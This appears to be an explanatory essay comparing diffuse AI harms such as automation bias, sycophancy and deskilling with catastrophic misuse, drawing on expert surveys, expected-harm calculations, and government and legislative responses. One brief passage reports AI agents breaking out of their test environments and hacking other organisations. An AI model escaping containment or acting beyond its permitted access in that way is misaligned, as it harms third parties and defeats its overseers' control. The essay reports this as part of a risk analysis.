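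"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, people use it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes the potentially harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

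The table shows how this applies to radiologists who rely too much on AI and to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid. Most of the measures for the grid come from Bernardi and colleagues.

| Step | Careless reading of scans | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | A radiologist accepts AI's reading without looking properly | Terrorists use AI to break into the grid's control systems |
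| Avoidance | Radiologists record their own reading before they see AI's | Countries cooperate to track and prosecute attackers |
| First harm | The radiologist misses a tumour | The power goes out |
| Defence | A second radiologist checks a sample of scans | Operators use AI to find and fix weaknesses first |
| Wider damage | The patient's cancer spreads | Hospitals and water supplies fail |
| Remedy | The hospital rechecks old scans and recalls patients | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers practise restarting the grid |

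Bernardi and colleagues then describe a three-step cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, compares possible responses, and carries out the best ones while measuring whether they work. A health authority could start by planting AI errors in practice scans at many hospitals to measure how many of them radiologists miss. It could then compare the errors caught and the cost of two responses: adding a second reader, and requiring radiologists to record their own view first. After adopting one, it would keep planting errors to see whether the benefit lasts.

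The last step matters because a measure that sounds protective can still fail. Bernardi and colleagues list human review of high-stakes decisions as a defence against losing control to AI, but the studies of human oversight described earlier suggest that reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes.

Adapting to a diffuse effect can also reduce a catastrophic risk. Engineers who regularly practise restarting the grid without AI can restore power sooner after an attack.

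### What governments and funders have done since 2024

Britain has gone further than most countries in studying these effects. In 2025 AISI set up a team on societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to adapt. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first four priorities as overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The team maps where people use AI, assesses who is vulnerable, develops ways to track the risks and tests remedies. It also planned to monitor AI's effects on the labour market, education and healthcare.

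In April 2025, AISI awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting society. Its publications list also includes a February 2026 pilot study of AI's effect on productivity at work, and a partnership with Microsoft in May that covers research on resilience. A productivity study measures what people achieve with AI, but adding a test without AI would make it useful for studying deskilling too.

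Other money comes mainly from AI companies and organisations linked to them. Bengio and colleagues list $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and $50 million from OpenAI for purposes that include public understanding of AI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, but it is unclear from the pledge how much will go to studying slow effects. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

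Bengio and colleagues argue that funding is short because those who don't pay also benefit. A hospital that pays for a good study of automation bias helps every other hospital, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, so more money would not guarantee more protection unless funders also paid to evaluate the results.

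*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a country could cope with shocks from advanced AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts them to measure what companies, including those that deploy AI agents, contribute to that resilience. Such indicators could reveal that a country has no backup for a critical system, but a good score would not prove that the country could handle a real crisis.

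### When everyone uses AI

Most of these methods need people who don't use AI, or who use it much less, and there are still some. In a survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limit their use, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. But they mostly do so because they worry about privacy and security, and people with those worries may also check information more carefully. A difference between them and heavy users might therefore have existed before either group tried a chatbot.

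Even when everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare different kinds of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials in which they adjusted a model's inner workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and followed people over time. Such a trial can show which design does more harm, but not how people would have fared without any chatbot. A later study can't show that either if nobody measured people's skills and habits beforehand. Professions that have not yet adopted AI widely could record how well their members work now, which would be much easier than trying to reconstruct it later.

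### Whether adaptation can keep up

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious people can use it. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this period, but it ends once a model that anyone can download and modify has the same capability. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best such models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An electricity company may need longer than the current gap to replace old control software.

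Careless checking has no such buffer, because it can begin as soon as people adopt a model, even an old one. It usually builds up more slowly, but research is slow too. A study that follows people for a year and takes six months to publish describes chatbots that many users have already replaced. Its results may still apply to newer chatbots if people become careless with any chatbot that is usually right.

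Regulators can save time by deciding in advance how to respond. A health authority could announce that hospitals must add a second reader if radiologists miss more than 6% of planted errors. The authority might set the wrong figure at first, but it could act on the next set of results without another year of debate about what they mean. Developers' capability thresholds already work in a similar way.

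## Whether diffuse effects matter more than severe misuse

A government that pays to plant errors in practice scans, or to follow chatbot users for years, can't spend the same money on preventing engineered pandemics. Several writers think more effort should go to diffuse effects. Their argument has four premises:

- diffuse effects are already happening
- they reach more than a billion people
- nobody has a clear duty to prevent them
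- they receive less attention than their expected harm warrants

The evidence in earlier sections supports the first premise better for sycophancy than for deskilling. The second is true of AI use, but far fewer people may be harmed. The third is partly true. Attorneys general and the European Commission have some relevant powers, but no single authority is responsible when a whole profession checks its work less carefully. Most of the dispute is about the last premise, which depends on how much harm each kind of risk does and how much attention it already gets.

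### Different versions of the argument

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a mild version of the argument that diffuse effects matter more. Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, quotes him as worrying that the focus on existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other problems. Mollick says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse too. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about benefits such as tutoring. He does not claim that the smaller problems add up to more harm than a catastrophe would cause.

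In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expected its effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, and argued that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. If AI is a normal technology in this sense, they wrote, risks such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. They call these diffuse risks "systemic", a term they use differently from EU law to mean large-scale harm that goes beyond the effects of any one AI system.

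Most items on their list are bigger and more political than a doctor's slightly careless reading of a scan. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said they should have made clearer that resilience, their preferred response to catastrophic risks, also matters for "more diffuse risks". They noted that AI companions and the harm from sycophancy had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted election manipulation had not happened.

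*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existential risk speculative and argues that governments should prioritise harms they can already demonstrate, including displaced workers, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of many factors with no single decisive event. Because this guess only describes what a disaster would look like if one happened, it doesn't imply that diffuse effects do more expected harm than misuse, which could be one of those factors.

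These writers mostly contrast present harms with extinction or a takeover by AI, and say less about whether present harms outweigh misuse by people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, but accepted that misuse of less capable AI could cause mass death. So someone can agree with them about superintelligence and still think biological weapons are a bigger problem than flattering chatbots.

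### Comparing expected harms

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. That gives 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a billion people use chatbots, and that chatbots cause one extra death a year for every 100,000 users, for example through bad medical advice. That is also 10,000 deaths a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

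| Assumption | Expected deaths a year from attacks | Expected deaths a year from the diffuse effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The attack kills 100 million people | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| The attack kills 50 people | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Chatbots cause one extra death per million users | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chatbots also prevent three deaths per 100,000 users | 10,000 | 20,000 fewer deaths |

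Attacks just above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths hardly matter in this comparison, since it would take about 200 of them a year to kill 10,000 people. The case for putting catastrophes first depends on much larger events.

Both key probabilities are very hard to measure. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%, and if the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 99%. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is right.

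The extra deaths among users would be almost as hard to detect. About 760 of every 100,000 people in the world die each year. By the formula in the previous section, a study would need more than a billion people in each group to detect one extra death per 100,000. Suicide kills about nine people in 100,000 a year, so even if all the extra deaths were suicides and the study counted only suicides, it would still need about 15 million people in each group.

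Deaths are also a poor measure of most diffuse effects, which rarely kill anyone. Suppose the average user loses the equivalent of nine hours of healthy life a year, or about a thousandth of a year, by relying on chatbots. A billion users would together lose a million healthy years. If each death in an attack means the loss of 40 healthy years, the 10,000 expected deaths come to 400,000 healthy years, less than half as much. Some philosophers deny that many tiny losses can add up to something worse than a death. Chatbots might also benefit the average user instead, by adding the equivalent of nine good hours a year.

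The irreversibility of human extinction is a reason to give severe misuse more weight than diffuse effects. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a yearly chance of one in 800,000 would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year. If we also count everyone who might have lived later, a far smaller probability is enough to outweigh every other concern.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids, although one could wipe us out. This is a good objection to arguments that need only a probability above zero. It is much weaker against an argument based on a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths, because neither number is extreme.

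The benefits of an AI system matter more for judging its overall effect than for deciding which harms to reduce first. A chatbot that causes one death and prevents three saves lives overall, so banning it would do harm. But its developer should still try to prevent the death it causes if that doesn't sacrifice the benefit. The same is true of a model that can provide detailed information about viruses, which can help doctors as well as attackers.

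In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right.

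The objection applies less to diffuse effects, because researchers can measure many of them in trials. But the lack of an estimate doesn't mean a risk is zero. A government that refuses to estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The vulnerability ratings that Hung and colleagues used came from the same survey. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them.

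The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how much harm they expected over five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

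A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
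| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, the experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and environmental harm a 12% chance. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts could choose three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. The two rankings also come from different groups of experts.

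These results show that many specialists take both severe misuse and slow economic harm seriously, but they can't show exactly which is worse. The average severity ratings of the top five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap.

The study also did not separate sudden events from diffuse ones. If a billion users each lost $20 a year for five years, their combined loss would reach $100 billion, the study's threshold for a catastrophe, even if nobody noticed a single event. The definition also includes disasters far less severe than the collapse of civilisation, such as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005.

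The 21% therefore can't be used in the earlier comparison. Spread evenly over five years, it would be about 4.6% a year, but some experts may have been thinking of a financial loss rather than a million deaths. Adding the percentages for different risks also wouldn't give the total chance of a catastrophe, because an engineered pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

The estimates may be too high as well. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. One that kills a million is much more likely, so the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict.

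Other features of the study probably bias its results against diffuse effects. Five years is a short time for a profession to lose a skill, and experts may find it easier to imagine an attack that crosses the threshold than a slow social change that does. The survey also ended in November 2025, before the developments of 2026.

The fall from 21% to 12% could mean that measures against weapons work especially well, or only that risks that start higher have more room to fall. The study could not separate these explanations. It also didn't examine which measures would work or what they would cost, so its results don't show how a government should divide its budget.

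### The case for putting catastrophes first

People who put catastrophes first can accept that diffuse effects already do harm. They argue that the worst events account for most of the expected harm, so anyone who judged the risk by a typical year would miss most of it. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills ten million. The smaller attack accounts for ten expected deaths a year and the larger one for 10,000.

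They can also repeat the earlier argument for narrow rules, that society can correct most diffuse effects but may get no second chance after an engineered pandemic. This argument is convincing where someone measures the effect and can still reverse it. It is weaker for the accumulative risks in which small effects destroy society's ability to respond.

Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring about attacks than about jobs. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a terrorist can use it without doing that. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They base their case on misuse on a separate argument about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and how well society can prepare. So AI could be "normal" in its effect on employment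 and still make severe misuse the larger problem.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to their original essay, argues that slow adoption provides more evidence about institutions than about AI. It describes biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

AI capabilities also rose sharply in 2026. Barak points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, which he takes as evidence that it could make and carry out long-term plans. In the incidents described earlier, AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that none of the conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe had materialised, but it used data only through 2025.

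Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions look doubtful too. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts both predictions as already wrong or soon to be. The British experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers are evidence against the second prediction, but not decisive, because they measured attitudes and donations to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often donate willingly.

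The two authors have since stated the limits of their view more explicitly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself by automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take that possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it.

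Rising AI capabilities could change the ranking quickly. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, expected deaths rise from 1,000 in the first year to 8,000 in the fourth and 16,000 in the fifth, when they exceed the 10,000 from the diffuse effect. The number of chatbot users can't keep doubling like this, because it is already above a billion and there are only about eight billion people.

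But a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a successful attack more likely, since defenders can use it too. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, because it makes software cheaper to check and repair. He is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but stopping a pandemic takes vaccines and protective equipment as well as information.

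### Where extra effort does most good

Even if we knew which harm was larger, we would still need to know how much of each the next $100 million would prevent. Suppose attacks and a diffuse effect would each cause 10,000 expected deaths a year if nobody did anything, and every $100 million spent on one of them halves its remaining deaths. The first $100 million spent on either problem prevents 5,000 deaths a year, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. If a government has already spent $200 million on attacks and nothing on the diffuse effect, its next $100 million would prevent four times as many deaths if spent on the diffuse effect.

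This is a better argument for shifting effort than the claim that diffuse effects are worse, because it holds even if the two harms are equally bad. But it assumes that money reduces both harms equally well, and evidence on training people to check AI output suggests that some cheap measures against automation bias achieve little.

It also assumes that each further step helps less than the one before, which may be wrong for weapons. If 90% of the companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, an attacker can order from the other 10%. The last few companies to start screening could then provide more protection than all the earlier ones combined.

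Existential risk has attracted large sums. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises one of the main arguments for that risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. AISI's 20 grants for protecting society came to at most £4 million. These two examples don't show what the whole field spends.

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, or at least don't require choosing between them. Transparency and better auditing can be useful whichever risk turns out to be larger. Stronger cyber defences for hospitals protect patients from attacks by humans as well as by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks.

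Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to Thompson, suggest that this neglect arises because resilience needs money from a legislature and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order. Efforts to address diffuse effects face the same obstacle, because hospitals, professional bodies and developers would all have to act.

Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. If only a few approved companies can offer the most capable models, attackers will find them harder to get, but those companies will gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose restricting who can have powerful AI, and argue that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the policy anyway. Barak accepts some restrictions but wants them limited to specific, measurable risks. Anyone who considers concentrated power a main danger has to weigh it against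 the protection such a restriction offers.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both. Richards and colleagues answer that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people copy each other in deciding what to worry about.

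That answer is plausible, but it describes how crowding out could happen without showing that it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down a version of the claim in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT led to more investment, and faster development then made people worry about extinction.

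In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

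News about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and slightly increased that concern in the first experiment. In the third and largest experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such difference.

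These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't rule out an effect from years of such headlines. People can also give every problem a high rating, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

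Media coverage does not fit the claim well either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with research papers on AI risk and found that journalists put more emphasis than researchers on harms to society, such as misinformation and economic damage, but also ranked malicious use higher. The study came out in July 2025, so it does not cover reporting on the more capable models of 2026.

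Funding is harder to judge. Donations to the Future of Life Institute crowded out research on deskilling only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that research, or if the institute's work drew other funders away from it. Neither the size of the donations nor the counts of AI safety papers described earlier show that this happened.

US states enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen of those bills became law. Only three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

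California is a useful case because it has had such a law the longest. Its legislature passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same year as SB 53. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes further bills from this year's session that concern employers, healthcare providers, chatbots and lawyers. One would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated decision.

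These counts show that a state can legislate on both kinds of harm, but they don't show how many other laws it would have passed without the debate about catastrophes. They also count a short notice requirement the same as a detailed safety law. A better test would compare the time that similar legislatures spent on other AI harms before and after some of them took up a frontier bill.

Lawmakers may neglect diffuse effects because they are hard to see and hard to write enforceable rules for, which has little to do with catastrophes. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* describes a study of state bills from 2025. A fifth of the bills concerned the government's own use of AI, and states otherwise concentrated on harms that are easy to see and rules that are easy to enforce. This would explain why they have passed laws on chatbots and children but done little about a gradual loss of professional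 skill.

*Regulating AI* (2026), which examined reports from state committees on AI, supports this explanation. Of the reports, 44% discussed misinformation, but none discussed the risk that AI might pursue its own goals. The committees still gave little sustained attention to the slow devaluation of human effort.
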